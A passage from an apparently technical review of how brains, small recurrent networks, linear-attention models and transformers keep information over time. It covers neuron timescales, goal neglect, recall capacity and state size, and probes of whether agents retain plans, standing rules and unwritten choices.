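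The number of incoming connections was a somewhat better predictor. Neurons with more of them tended to have longer timescales, with a correlation of 0.164. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, and it barely changed in five later releases of the wiring map, but the number of connections accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how the neurons rank by timescale.

Zenari and colleagues explain the link between a neuron's number of connections and its timescale by echoes. A neuron affects its neighbours, and if they connect back to it with similar strength, its activity returns a moment later. A neuron with more connections gets a stronger echo. In their simulations, the number of connections made no difference to a neuron's timescale unless the strengths of the connections in the two directions were correlated. Adding that correlation while keeping the same spread of connection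 numbers raised the median timescale from 3.5 to about 12.5 units of simulated time. The strength of the link was 0.159 in the simulations, close to the measured 0.164, but this is weak support for the theory because they had set the strength of the echo to match the data.

They also varied the size of whole networks, up to 10,000 units. In two earlier kinds of model, including the one Shi and colleagues favour, which has a few very strong connections, the differences between units' timescales shrank as the network grew. The differences persisted in models where units received feedback of varying strength. This agrees with the result for linear networks, where the number of units does not set the decay time.

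Comparing species gives a much wider range of sizes. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, compared rhythms across mammalian brains that differ up to 17,000-fold in volume, and found that most rhythms keep nearly the same frequency. Larger brains compensate for their longer distances with faster connections. Slow waves during sleep travel at 1.2 to 7 metres per second across the human cortex, but at only 0.02 to 0.1 metres per second in rats. The main exception is the theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, which runs at 6 to 10 cycles per second in rodents and 1 to 4 in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues suggest that conduction delays slow this rhythm in species with a larger hippocampus.

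A rhythm's frequency doesn't determine its decay time, however, since a rhythm of ten cycles per second may stay regular for two cycles or two hundred. In *Consistent hierarchies of single-neuron timescales in mice, macaques and humans*, Zeisler, Love and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison by estimating the timescales of 13,755 single neurons in five brain areas, using the same method for all three species. In every species, the hippocampus had the shortest timescales and the anterior cingulate cortex the longest. Human neurons had longer timescales than those of the other species in the orbitofrontal cortex but shorter ones in the amygdala. A human brain is more than a thousand times the size of a mouse's, so if timescales generally lengthened with brain size, the effect should have been easy to see. However, the analysis excluded timescales above one second, so it could have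 missed a difference among the slowest neurons.

The comparison between species shows that a network can grow enormously without its activity becoming slower, but it doesn't prove that size cannot lengthen timescales. Brain timing may have stayed constant through evolution because animals of every size need the same timing. Buzsáki and colleagues point out that the proteins that contract muscles work at similar speeds across mammals, and that brains can change their timing when the body requires it. Breathing rhythms, for example, range from one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 a minute in mice. A language model has no muscles to coordinate, and its developers can train it for whatever timescale helps with a task.

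Correlations within a brain also leave the cause open. Highly connected neurons may be of a different cell type, and that could make them slow. Shi and colleagues found that patterns of gene activity predicted 14% of the variation in timescales, compared with 2.5% for the region a neuron was in. Interventions can give better evidence of cause. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching off frontal areas disrupted the gathering of evidence over longer periods than switching off sensory areas did. This links frontal areas to slower computation but doesn't show what would happen if those areas were larger. In an artificial network, an experimenter can test the effect of size by doubling the number of units and retraining the network on the same task.

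### From milliseconds to hours

The longest timescale that Murray and colleagues found was 340 milliseconds, and a signal with that timescale loses 95% of its correlation within a second. To keep 37% at the end of an eight-hour working day, it would need a timescale about 85,000 times longer. Some neurons outside the cortex are much slower. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* reports that firing decays over 0.5 to 50 seconds in the system that holds a larval zebrafish's eyes in position. Even at 50 seconds, less than 0.001% would remain after ten minutes, so people who pursue a goal all day must be keeping it in some other way.

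Neurons may hold information over short periods through persistent activity, in which they keep one another firing after the stimulus has gone. This feedback replaces activity that leaks away, so the activity can outlast the neurons' intrinsic timescales. Cirillo, Fascianelli and colleagues (2018) nevertheless found a link between the two in *Neural Intrinsic Timescales in the Macaque Dorsal Premotor Cortex*. They trained monkeys to reject the target chosen on the previous trial and pick the other one, and neurons with longer intrinsic timescales tended to represent the target location more strongly through the delay. Persistent activity is the closest counterpart to an artificial network's recurrent state, and the drift that Burak and Fiete analysed limits how precisely persistent activity can hold a value.

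A second possibility is a short-term change in the synapses, the connections between neurons. Recent firing makes some synapses stronger or weaker for anywhere from less than a second to several seconds. The neurons can then fall silent, and the next input will still produce a different response because it passes through the altered connections. A recording of spikes during the silence would show no trace of the information. These synaptic changes are loosely similar to the matrix that a modern recurrent network updates at every token.

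Neither mechanism needs to last all day, because the brain can retrieve a goal from long-term memory. Buzsáki and colleagues attribute lasting traces to changes in synapses that come with use. Suppose an engineer hears in the morning that nobody may touch the production database, then spends hours on other work and thinks about the rule only when the database's name appears on the screen. The engineer's brain has to store the rule, and seeing the name has to trigger its recall in time, but no group of neurons has to keep firing in between.

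The intrinsic timescale is therefore a poor estimate of how long a person can follow an instruction, just as it is for a transformer with the rule in its cache. A person can still fail to follow a stored instruction if nothing prompts them to recall it. For example, the engineer may never think of the rule if they see only an unfamiliar server address.

### Goal neglect in people

People can also fail to act on a rule that they learned moments ago and still remember. Duncan and colleagues (1996) called this goal neglect. In their experiment, pairs of characters flashed side by side, and participants had to read out the letters on one side while ignoring any digits. Towards the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch from then on, with plus meaning right and minus meaning left. Some participants carried on as if the sign had not appeared, even though they could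 correctly state what it meant when asked.

These participants still knew the rule, so loss is an unlikely explanation. Override is also unlikely, since they had nothing to gain by ignoring the sign. The language models that Zhu and Yuan tested had a similar gap between stating a rule and following it, but this similarity in behaviour does not show a shared mechanism.

Goal neglect was more common among people who scored low on tests of general intelligence and among patients with frontal lobe damage. It was also more likely when the task was new, when it made several demands at once and when nothing alerted people to their mistakes. Each trial was short, so long delays could not have caused the failure. This suggests that an agent on a long job may fail to follow a prohibition soon after reading it, if the work makes many other demands and nothing signals that the rule now applies.

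## Small trained networks: varying size and architecture

Language models of different sizes have usually been trained on different text and often differ in architecture too, so when one follows an instruction for longer, size is only one possible reason. Researchers can train small networks that differ in only one property, often on a single graphics card. But the tasks these networks learn are simple, and success at them may have little to do with following an instruction.

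### How training lengthens timescales

In *Emergent Mechanisms for Long Timescales Depend on Training Curriculum and Affect Performance* (2024), Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two tasks that let them set exactly how far back the networks had to remember. In both tasks, the network receives a stream of random bits, one per step. In delayed matching, it reports at every step whether the newest bit equals the one that arrived N − 1 steps earlier. In N-parity, it reports whether the last N bits contain an odd number of ones.

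Suppose N is 5 and the last five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. They contain three ones, so the answer is "odd". If the next bit is 1, the window becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the answer is still "odd" because the bit that dropped out was also a 1. Misremembering a single bit gives the wrong answer, so an approximate memory of the recent bits is no use.

Every network had 500 units, each with its own time constant. Training could adjust the time constants as well as the connections. A unit with a time constant of 1 keeps none of its own past activity, so a network of such units can hold memories only by passing activity between them.

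Networks that started training at an N above about 10 struggled. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues therefore raised N one step each time accuracy reached 98%. Some networks had to solve only the newest N, while others also had to keep solving every earlier N.

| | Only the newest N | Every N so far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest N reliably solved, parity | about 35 | about 100 |
| Largest N reliably solved, delayed matching | about 90 | about 100 |
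| Units' own time constants as N rises | lengthen | shrink towards 1 |

Training stopped at N = 101, so the right-hand column may understate what those networks could learn. In both groups, the network's overall activity slowed as the task demanded more memory. In networks that had to solve only the newest N, this came partly from slower individual units, while the others relied on their connections. Fixing every unit's time constant at 1 clearly held back the first group but did not harm the second. The networks had the same size and design and worked on the same kind of problem, so this difference in how they remembered came from their training.

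The networks that relied on connections were also more robust. At N = 30, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues removed the 20 units with the longest time constants, 4% of the network. This badly damaged the networks with slow units but had little effect on the others. Random changes to the connection weights also did less harm to the networks that relied on connections for memory. Slow activity that comes from connections is therefore not always as fragile as the linear theory suggests. The networks that relied on connections also adapted faster when N jumped from 16 to a higher value. The networks that had dropped their old tasks could no longer solve them, even after the experimenters retrained the readout.

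In the sturdier group, the average timescale of individual units levelled off at large N, while the summed activity of the network kept slowing. On the parity task, the number of independent activity patterns also grew almost in proportion to N. Someone recording from a few units, as neuroscientists do, would have missed much of this. The same step-by-step training also helped two gated designs, GRUs and LSTMs, learn large values of N. But all the networks had about 500 units, so the experiment did not test the effect of network size.

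### Rearranging the same time constants

If connections can supply slow activity, it is unclear how much a unit's own time constant matters. *Intrinsic Timescale Placement Shapes Temporal Computation and Learning in Recurrent Networks* (Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis, 2026) measured this in networks of 64 units. In some networks all units shared one learned time constant, and in others each unit learned its own. In the hardest version of one task, the network had to recover two hidden signals from noisy mixtures, with one signal changing 16 times more slowly than the other. A score of 0 means the network did no better than an ideal estimate from the current input alone, and 1 means it matched the best possible estimate from all the input so far.

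| Connections between units | Score with one shared time constant | Gain from separate time constants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.257 |
| Random and fixed | 0.934 | 0.029 |
| Trained | 0.994 | 0.002 |

Mixed time constants helped units without connections a lot, but made almost no difference in a network with trained connections, which produced varied timescales themselves. In networks trained to recall inputs after fixed delays, the effective timescales of units that shared one time constant typically differed by about 5% without connections and by a factor of about three with trained connections.

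Abulikemu and colleagues then varied only which unit got which time constant. Each network had 128 units, random connections that never changed, and the same 128 time constants, from 40 to 640 milliseconds. Some units contribute more than others to a network's slowest modes, the patterns of activity that fade last. These units got the longest time constants in the "aligned" arrangement and the shortest in the reversed one.

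Only the readout was trainable. The four tasks included holding a direction, or a decision based on noisy evidence, over delays of up to 2,400 milliseconds. After 2,400 milliseconds, a lone unit with a time constant of 640 milliseconds would have 2.4% of its activity left. At that delay, the aligned arrangement gave lower error on all four tasks in each of three types of random network. Its advantage generally grew with the delay up to around 1,600 to 2,000 milliseconds, then shrank. At 1,600 milliseconds, the reversed arrangement's error rate on the decision task was 8.3 percentage points higher. Disturbing the slow modes during the delay removed more of the aligned arrangement's advantage than disturbing the fast modes by a similar amount, which is good evidence that the slow modes were responsible.

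Abulikemu and colleagues also tested networks of 64, 128 and 256 units. Alignment helped on average in all 36 combinations of task, network type and size, although in the smallest networks 4 of the 12 effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They ran this test at 1,600 milliseconds because at 2,400 the 64-unit networks were close to guessing in every arrangement. A network with fixed random connections can apparently be too small to hold even one direction for a couple of seconds.

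Placement mattered less once the connections were trained. Aligned networks still improved faster early in training, and their lead grew with the delay, but training reduced the reversed networks' disadvantage. When Abulikemu and colleagues also trained the time constants, the networks did not become aligned, and the correlation between a unit's time constant and its part in the slow modes ended at about −0.02. Training can therefore find good solutions to these tasks other than alignment.

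The human cortex does show some alignment. Abulikemu and colleagues compared a wiring map averaged over 327 people with timescales from magnetic recordings of 33 people's brains. Across 400 regions, slower regions tended to take a larger part in the slow modes of the wiring, with a correlation of 0.565 that was only just significant (p = 0.048) against maps rotated around the brain's surface. In a model of the cortex, time constants in the measured order gave a wider spread of effective timescales than about 97% of the rotated orders. Using the measured timescales as built-in time constants is an assumption, though, because they already include the effect of connections. A model with identical time constants everywhere produced a similar map, with a correlation of 0.523 (p = 0.063), so the wiring alone may account for much of the pattern.

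### Separating state size from parameter count

Adding units to an ordinary recurrent network gives it both a larger state and more trained weights. Linear attention, whose recurrent state is a matrix, lets an experimenter change one without the other. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) did this in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, using an associative recall test. As in Zhou's proof, the model reads random key-value pairs and must give the right value when a key appears again.

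In the simplest version of linear attention, which has no gate, the matrix is a running sum of the products of keys k and values v. Multiplying it by a query q gives

output = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₙ)vₙ.

If the query matches k₁ and is unrelated to the other keys, the output is v₁. In practice the keys overlap a little, so the output also includes some of every other value. This interference grows with the number of pairs, so recall gets worse gradually instead of failing at a fixed limit.

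Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the number of pairs recalled was close to S/32, where S is the number of entries in the state. Their vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, half keys and half values. Their standard small model has a width of 64, meaning it represents each token by 64 numbers, and four heads, each with a 16 by 16 matrix. Its state has 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 entries, so it should recall about 32 pairs. When it reads 64 pairs, it gets about half right. If the width doubles to 128, each matrix becomes 32 by 32, S rises to 4,096, and the model recalls about 128 pairs.

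They also held S fixed and varied the rest of the model. The parameter count ranged from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16, and most of the results stayed close to S/32. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided matrices. This is the clearest evidence that a model can gain parameters without gaining memory. However, most of the added parameters were in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each of the 8,192 tokens and takes up 4.2 million parameters at a width of 512. The test is therefore only weak evidence of what adding layers would do.

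The models also recalled far less than the formal bounds on fixed-size states allow. At 16 bits per entry, a state with 1,024 entries can hold more than 1,300 values of 12 bits each, about 40 times as many as the model recalled.

The pattern held at a realistic scale. One layer of the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained has eight 128-by-128 matrices, or 131,072 entries. At the ratio of roughly S/36 found with a larger vocabulary, such a layer should recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on up to 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet, which erases what the state holds under a key before writing the new value, recalled 3,442 of the 4,096, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

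Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, instead enlarged the state while adding few parameters. Their layer stores each value under two keys, which turns the state from one matrix into a stack of matrices. A stack of 16 held roughly 16 times as many pairs as a single matrix, while the parameter count, excluding the token table, rose by only 8%.

A network with far fewer weights can also cope with longer spans of time. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (Sarkar and Howard, 2026) compared five recurrent designs with states of equal size. The most general one could learn any connections. The most restricted had a fixed set of time constants, each a constant multiple of the one before, and under 0.05% as many trainable weights. The networks learned to classify sequences of 81 symbols built up from "letters", "words"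 and "sentences", and then had to classify slower versions without further training. The general network's accuracy dropped as soon as the speed changed, while the restricted network made no errors even when the sequences ran 729 times slower. But Sarkar and Howard had designed the restricted network to respond the same way at every speed, and slowing a sequence down adds nothing new to remember. The result therefore shows that structure can matter more than the number of weights when the tempo changes, but not that the restricted network can hold more.

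### What ordinary training does not teach

The layer that recalled 3,442 pairs was trained only on that task. To see what ordinary training achieves, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models of about 340 million parameters on educational web text. One used standard softmax attention, and four used versions of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size state. Their layers were otherwise the same. All five models predicted most tokens about equally well. But when a rare word appeared for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first and with the same token just before it, the softmax model typically gave the word 1.7 to 2.3 times as much probability as the linear attention models did. The gap was much smaller when a different token came before the word.

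A copying test showed the gap more clearly. The model reads a passage, then reads it again, predicting each token from those before it. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model got 95.4% of the tokens right and DeltaNet got 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did little better than the 50% it could guess without having seen the passage before. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained DeltaNet specifically on copying, and its accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%. Its state was the same size as before, so the earlier failure was not due to a lack of room. But the training reduced its accuracy on text it had not already seen, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

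After the same training, the softmax model copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens but got only 3% right at 8,192, while DeltaNet still got 62% right at 16,384. A transformer can fail to use tokens that are still in its cache if they are at distances that did not occur in its training.

The gates can also cause forgetting. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained six single-layer models, all with 131,072 entries, to copy 4,096 random tokens. They then calculated the half-life of each part of the state, the number of tokens after which the gates alone would halve its contents.

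| Design | Gates | Half-life in tokens | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | no decay | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | none | no decay | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | over a billion | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | one per head | mostly about 200,000 | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention | one per channel | under 1 in 31% of channels | 66.8% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per channel | under 1 in 44% of channels | 48.5% |

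The models with a separate gate for every channel (one row of a head's matrix) have the finest control over what they forget, but they were the worst at copying. Large parts of their state lost their contents almost at once, even though the task was only to remember. Holding all the gates open after training made copying worse, with Kimi Delta Attention dropping to 0.4%, so the rest of the network had come to depend on the rapid forgetting. These figures come from one training run per design, but they show that a gate that could stay open for a billion tokens will not necessarily learn to do so.

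Training on ordinary text does little to teach a model long-distance recall. In the text that Lindqvist and Orvieto used, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. They therefore tried two gentler changes to training: repeating some sentences later in the same text, and giving extra weight to tokens that distant text helps to predict. With both changes in place throughout training, the fixed-state model, Kimi Delta Attention, improved from 21.0% to 48.9% accuracy at extracting facts from documents, though its general language modelling got slightly worse. That brought it close to the softmax transformer, which scored 52.1% after ordinary training. The transformer also improved, to 65.4%, with both changes during only the last fifth of training.

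### Transformers, fixed-state models and hybrids

Sieberling and colleagues compared all three kinds of model at about 400 million parameters. Their hybrids have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax attention layer. In the table, "Recall" is the average accuracy on six tasks that involve finding information in a text, and "Hidden facts" is the average on eight tests of finding details, such as numbers, planted in a long text.

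| Model | Memory at 64,000 tokens | Recall | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 805 MB | 41.6% | 48.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 6 MB | 26.2% | 21.7% |
| Hybrid | 206 MB | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| Hybrid, cache twice as large | 407 MB | 45.3% | 53.0% |
| Hybrid, recurrent state four times as large | 220 MB | 44.5% | 56.3% |

The model with only a fixed state did much worse than the others. The basic hybrid did slightly better than the transformer with about a quarter of the memory. Enlarging the hybrid's recurrent state added 14 MB of memory and helped more with hidden facts than doubling its cache, which added 201 MB. On recall, the difference between the two enlarged hybrids was no larger than the variation between training runs. The mixture of layers may not be the only reason the hybrids did well, because the transformer encoded the position of each token and the hybrids' attention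 layers did not.

Recall in real text depended on more than state size. Finding an answer in a document takes some understanding of the question, which recalling random pairs does not. Sieberling and colleagues raised Gated DeltaNet's recall score from 26.2% to 33.1% by making its state eight times as large, which added about 1% more parameters. A version with 1.3 billion parameters and only twice the original state scored 36.1%, but it had also trained on more than three times as much text, so the gain could come from parameters, data or both. The same mix of causes complicates any comparison between large and small chat models.

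How the state was enlarged also mattered. Sieberling and colleagues quadrupled the size of Gated DeltaNet's state in several ways while keeping the total number of parameters about equal. Storing each value under two keys raised the recall score to 31.1%. Widening the values raised it only to 27.5%, and it made the model worse at predicting the text of long books, because the extra parameters had to be taken from other parts of the network.

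A model can also limit its memory by keeping some tokens exactly and discarding the rest. In *State Space Attention*, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a transformer that can read only a fixed number of tokens at a time, with a small second network that chooses which to keep. Whenever the memory is full, this network scores each stored chunk of text against the newest candidate and discards the lowest-scoring one. In one test, the model had to reproduce a marked passage from a sequence of 3,072 tokens, though it could read only 128 at a time. It got 98.7% right, compared with 0% for always discarding the oldest text and 2.9% for discarding at random. Full attention scored 100%. So did Gated DeltaNet and two designs that combine recurrence with exact storage, because everything outside the marked passage was noise that a recurrent state could ignore.

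A harder test required models to chain several lookups using a source read much earlier in a long input. When the source was at the beginning, Çakar and Pehlevan's model came within one percentage point of full attention, while the other models with limited memory were at chance. No model solved the task when the source could be anywhere. The position of an instruction may therefore affect how well such a system uses it. In their 400-million-parameter model, the network that selected what to keep used position alone on texts of about 8,000 tokens after ordinary language training. It began to use content only after further training on long-context tasks.

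### Recall on cue and standing rules

In the recall tests, a key or the opening words of a passage appear again as a cue, and the model supplies what came next. A standing rule usually has no such cue. For example, an agent about to rewrite a production table is looking at a failed test and a half-written command, and neither need contain any words from the instruction never to change the production database.

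In Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests, models recalled words from a document much more often when prompted with the exact text before them than when asked a question. The documents answered trivia questions, but each answer was replaced with random words so that the models could not rely on facts learned in training. When asked the original question, the softmax model gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and the Kimi Delta Attention model 14.4%. When prompted with the four words just before the replacement in the document, they gave it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the replacements were absurd answers. For example, one document had "Syrup Check" in place of David Bowie, and a model may well be less likely to give that as the name of a singer. Even so, the information was equally available in both cases, and the question alone usually failed to retrieve it.

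To obey the database rule, a model must either connect the command to the rule by meaning or carry the rule forward in a form that affects every action. None of these experiments tested either ability. Even a network with a large capacity may write the forbidden command if nothing in its training taught it to look for a rule at that moment.

Training for this is also harder than training for recall. In N-parity, every step tests the network's memory and every mistake produces a correction, but a prohibition may matter only once in hundreds of steps. Çakar and Pehlevan had a similar difficulty teaching their model what to keep, because text can go unused for a hundred steps and then become essential. Once the model has discarded a chunk, ordinary training doesn't show that keeping it would have helped. They solved this by replaying failed examples with a discarded chunk restored, and rewarding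 the choice to keep it if the answer was then correct. In their tests with 400 million parameters, neither of the two runs without this step learned to retrieve anything.

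## Measurements inside language models

Anyone with the weights of an open language model can record every number it computes while it reads and change some of those numbers to see the effect. This lets researchers look directly for traces of earlier text in the model's activations, the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer. Most of their measurements use ordinary prose or short simulated tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about standing instructions.

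### Slow units in LSTMs

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) measured how long individual units in an LSTM language model retain earlier context. The model read the second half of a long sentence from *Anna Karenina*, either after its real first half or after an unrelated passage. Both versions ended with the same words, so any difference in a unit's activity during those words had to come from what preceded them. The paper defined a unit's timescale as the number of words it took for that difference to fall by half. Of 635 units in the upper layer, about 70% had timescales under three words and only about 13% had timescales above seven. An LSTM with 100 units per layer instead of 650 also had only a few units with long timescales.

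When Chien and colleagues switched off ten of the slowest units, predictions got worse only for the last words of sentences, where the most context has built up. If a full stop came between the changed passage and the shared words, most units lost the earlier context and showed almost no difference from then on.

Mahto and colleagues found that the training text shapes these timescales. They trained the same network on English and on artificial text that preserved only how often one word follows another. The units' timescales had a long tail of slow values after training on English, but clustered around one short value after training on the artificial text.

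### Correlations between activations

A transformer has no forget gate from which to read a timescale. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, instead adapt the autocorrelation function, which neuroscientists apply to spike counts. For a given layer, they record the activation φ at each token, subtract the average activation, and rescale the result so that its average squared length is 1. They then take the activations at two tokens separated by a lag of τ, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products and average over many texts:

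c(τ) = average of φ(T−τ) · φ(T).

Suppose a fifth of the squared length comes from a component that marks the text as a legal document. That component adds 0.2 to the autocorrelation at every lag for as long as the legal text continues.

Cagnetta and Acevedo first tested the measure on an artificial language in which they knew what could persist. Each sentence has 32 tokens. A hidden symbol generates each pair of neighbouring tokens, a higher symbol generates each pair of those symbols, and so on up to one symbol for the whole sentence. Each symbol governs 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. In the fourth layer of a five-layer transformer trained on this language, the autocorrelation fell in steps at the lags where these spans end. The model's codes for the hidden symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation. During training, each new step in the curve appeared when the model learned the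 next level of symbols. This is good evidence that the measure detects real structure, though it comes from one language and one training run.

They then measured five open models (Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B) on two collections of English text. In each model, the autocorrelation summed over all lags grew roughly steadily from early layers to late ones.

Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders to find out what was persisting. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and people can often recognise what activates it, such as legal language or text inside quotation marks. A feature is active at a token if it appears in the sum for that token. Its persistence is the average length of its unbroken runs of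 active tokens, where a run from token 12 to token 19 has length 8. The median persistence of features also grew with depth, although it levelled off or dipped in the last quarter of the network. It correlated strongly with the summed autocorrelation across each model's layers.

Frequency alone could explain this match, because a feature that is active often has long runs by chance. If its active tokens fall at random, a feature active at 10% of tokens has runs of 1.1 tokens on average, and one active at 90% has runs of 10. To test this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, which preserves how often each feature is active but destroys the order. The growth of persistence with depth largely disappeared, so frequency does not explain it.

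The part of the autocorrelation that survived the shuffling came from the average activation of each text, which all its tokens share. After Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted that average, the autocorrelation still tracked persistence, but it stopped growing in about the second half of the network. The extra correlation in the deepest layers thus comes largely from something constant throughout a text, such as its topic. A standing instruction might also appear as such a constant, in which case subtracting the average would remove the signal that matters for an agent.

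A final test used long runs of highly persistent features. It removed the feature from every token in the run except the last, then recalculated how strongly the earlier activations correlated with the last one. The control removed a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist. The ranges below cover the two collections of text.

| Model | Fall after removing one persistent feature | Fall after removing all active features | Fall after removing one brief feature |
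|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12–13% | 44–60% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3–4% | 59–68% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 53% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 64–68% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 66–68% | 0.1–0.2% |

Some of this fall is arithmetic, since removing a shared component from one of two lists shrinks their product. The size of the fall is more informative, because a single feature among thousands accounted for 3% to 13% of the correlation. But the calculation edits recorded activations and does not involve the model's output, so it cannot show whether these features affect what the model does.

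The evidence on model size is also limited. The growth with depth was measured across layers of the same model, so it does not show that a model with more layers remembers for longer. The two Gemma models, the only pair from one family, gave similar results in the removal test, while Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B differed more from each other despite having about the same number of parameters.

The choice of text is a bigger limitation when applying these measurements to long-running agents. An encyclopedia article about whales keeps mentioning whales, so each paragraph gives the model new evidence about the topic. But an agent might read a rule about the production database once, followed by hours of test output that doesn't repeat it.

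### Replay pairing

*Plans Don't Persist* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tracked a plan that an agent writes once and then needs for many steps. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At step 2, the agent stated its complete plan in response to a message, and the plan stayed in the history for the rest of the task.

Mehta and Datta afterwards replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the request and the plan cut out. They discarded whatever the model wrote during the replay, so the two histories never diverged in any other event. At each step they compared the activations at the last token:

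plan signal = 1 − cos(angle between the activations with and without the plan).

The signal is 0 if the two activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The histories are identical before the plan appears, so the signal there was 0 apart from rounding error.

| Steps after the plan | Llama-3.1-70B, 80 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.382 |
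| 2 | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

The larger model had a somewhat larger signal at first, but both models lost most of it one step later. On a question-answering task, the 70B model's signal fell even faster, from 0.445 to 0.036. In Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, the signal instead rose from 0.030 at the second step to about 0.13 by the nineteenth.

The first version of *Plans Don't Persist*, posted in June 2026, presented the fall in the Llama models as evidence that standard agents "do not carry plans forward as persistent state". In a later version, retitled *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta say that the method cannot show forgetting.

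The main reason is that the plan stays in the first history, so at step 5 it is still in the cache and the model can attend to it whenever it becomes relevant. A small signal shows only that having the plan makes little difference to the activation at one token. Chien and colleagues used almost the same design on LSTMs, where the result is more informative because once an LSTM's states after two different passages become identical, the differences between the passages can no longer affect the output. Two transformer activations can be identical at one token and differ again at the next, because the caches behind them still differ.

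Removing the plan in the replay also shortens the history, shifts the position of everything that follows, and deletes an exchange between user and agent. At the first step after the plan, the most recent text is a long numbered list in only one of the runs. By the second step, the most recent text in both runs is the same action and its result. Unrelated text of the same length as the plan might therefore produce much the same spike and fall. To rule this out, researchers would have to replace the plan with filler of equal length or with a shuffled version of itself, which Mehta and Datta list as future work.

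Even the steepness of the fall depends on the scale. A signal of 0.453 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees, 0.110 to about 27 degrees, and 0.027 to about 13. Measured in degrees, the first-step drop is about twofold instead of fourfold. The numbers also vary a good deal with the setup. In a separate comparison on five tasks, the same 70B model had a first-step signal of only 0.099, while all six task types in the main experiment averaged at least 0.445.

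That comparison was with a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1. Its signal was only 0.022, but this understated how strongly the plan registered. The model kept restating parts of the plan in its written reasoning, and this text remained in the replay after the plan was removed. When Mehta and Datta also removed the earlier reasoning, the signal rose to 0.058. The same procedure changed the ordinary Llama model's signal by only about 5%, because that model writes no separate reasoning. A reasoning agent can thus copy its plan back into its context as it works, and a later copy may guide it after the original is gone.

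However, cutting the reasoning from only one history makes the two histories differ by more text at every step, which could by itself produce a slowly rising signal like the one in Qwen3. The direction of the signal alone doesn't show whether a model is retaining or forgetting information.

### Choices that the model never writes down

A plan is text, so a model can always reread it. Huang, Sun and colleagues tested whether models can keep to a choice that appears nowhere in the text in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that it had chosen one, they asked about a single number, such as "is it 4?". They repeated this 200 times for each number, starting afresh each time.

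If the model has really settled on a number and answers honestly, it says yes to 4 exactly as often as it has chosen 4. The rates of "yes" over all ten numbers must therefore add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less, because these models answered no to almost every number when asked whether they had chosen it. One version of GPT-4o came close to the correct total, at 1.085, but only by coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

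A sum of 1 would not prove that a model had remembered anything, either, because a model that picked a number only when the question arrived, without being influenced by the question, would also produce that sum. The test can therefore only rule out that the model had settled on a number beforehand.

Huang and colleagues also tested models with a number trick. The model secretly picks four numbers, duplicates them, and follows instructions to move some, set one aside and discard others. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number left equals the one set aside, whatever the starting numbers were. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 allow a rough comparison of scale on both tests.

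| Llama 3.1 model | Sum of "yes" rates (should be 1) | Number tricks correct, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.98 | 20 |
| 70B | 0.47 | 7 |
| 405B | 1.20 | 39 |

Performance did not improve steadily with model size. The largest model did best at the trick, but the middle one did worst at both tasks. Written reasoning made far more difference than size. DeepSeek-R1 got all 150 tricks right and o3-mini got 145, because a reasoning model can write down four numbers when it has to answer and then work through every instruction in writing. Reasoning models still did poorly at the guessing game, where the sum was 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1.

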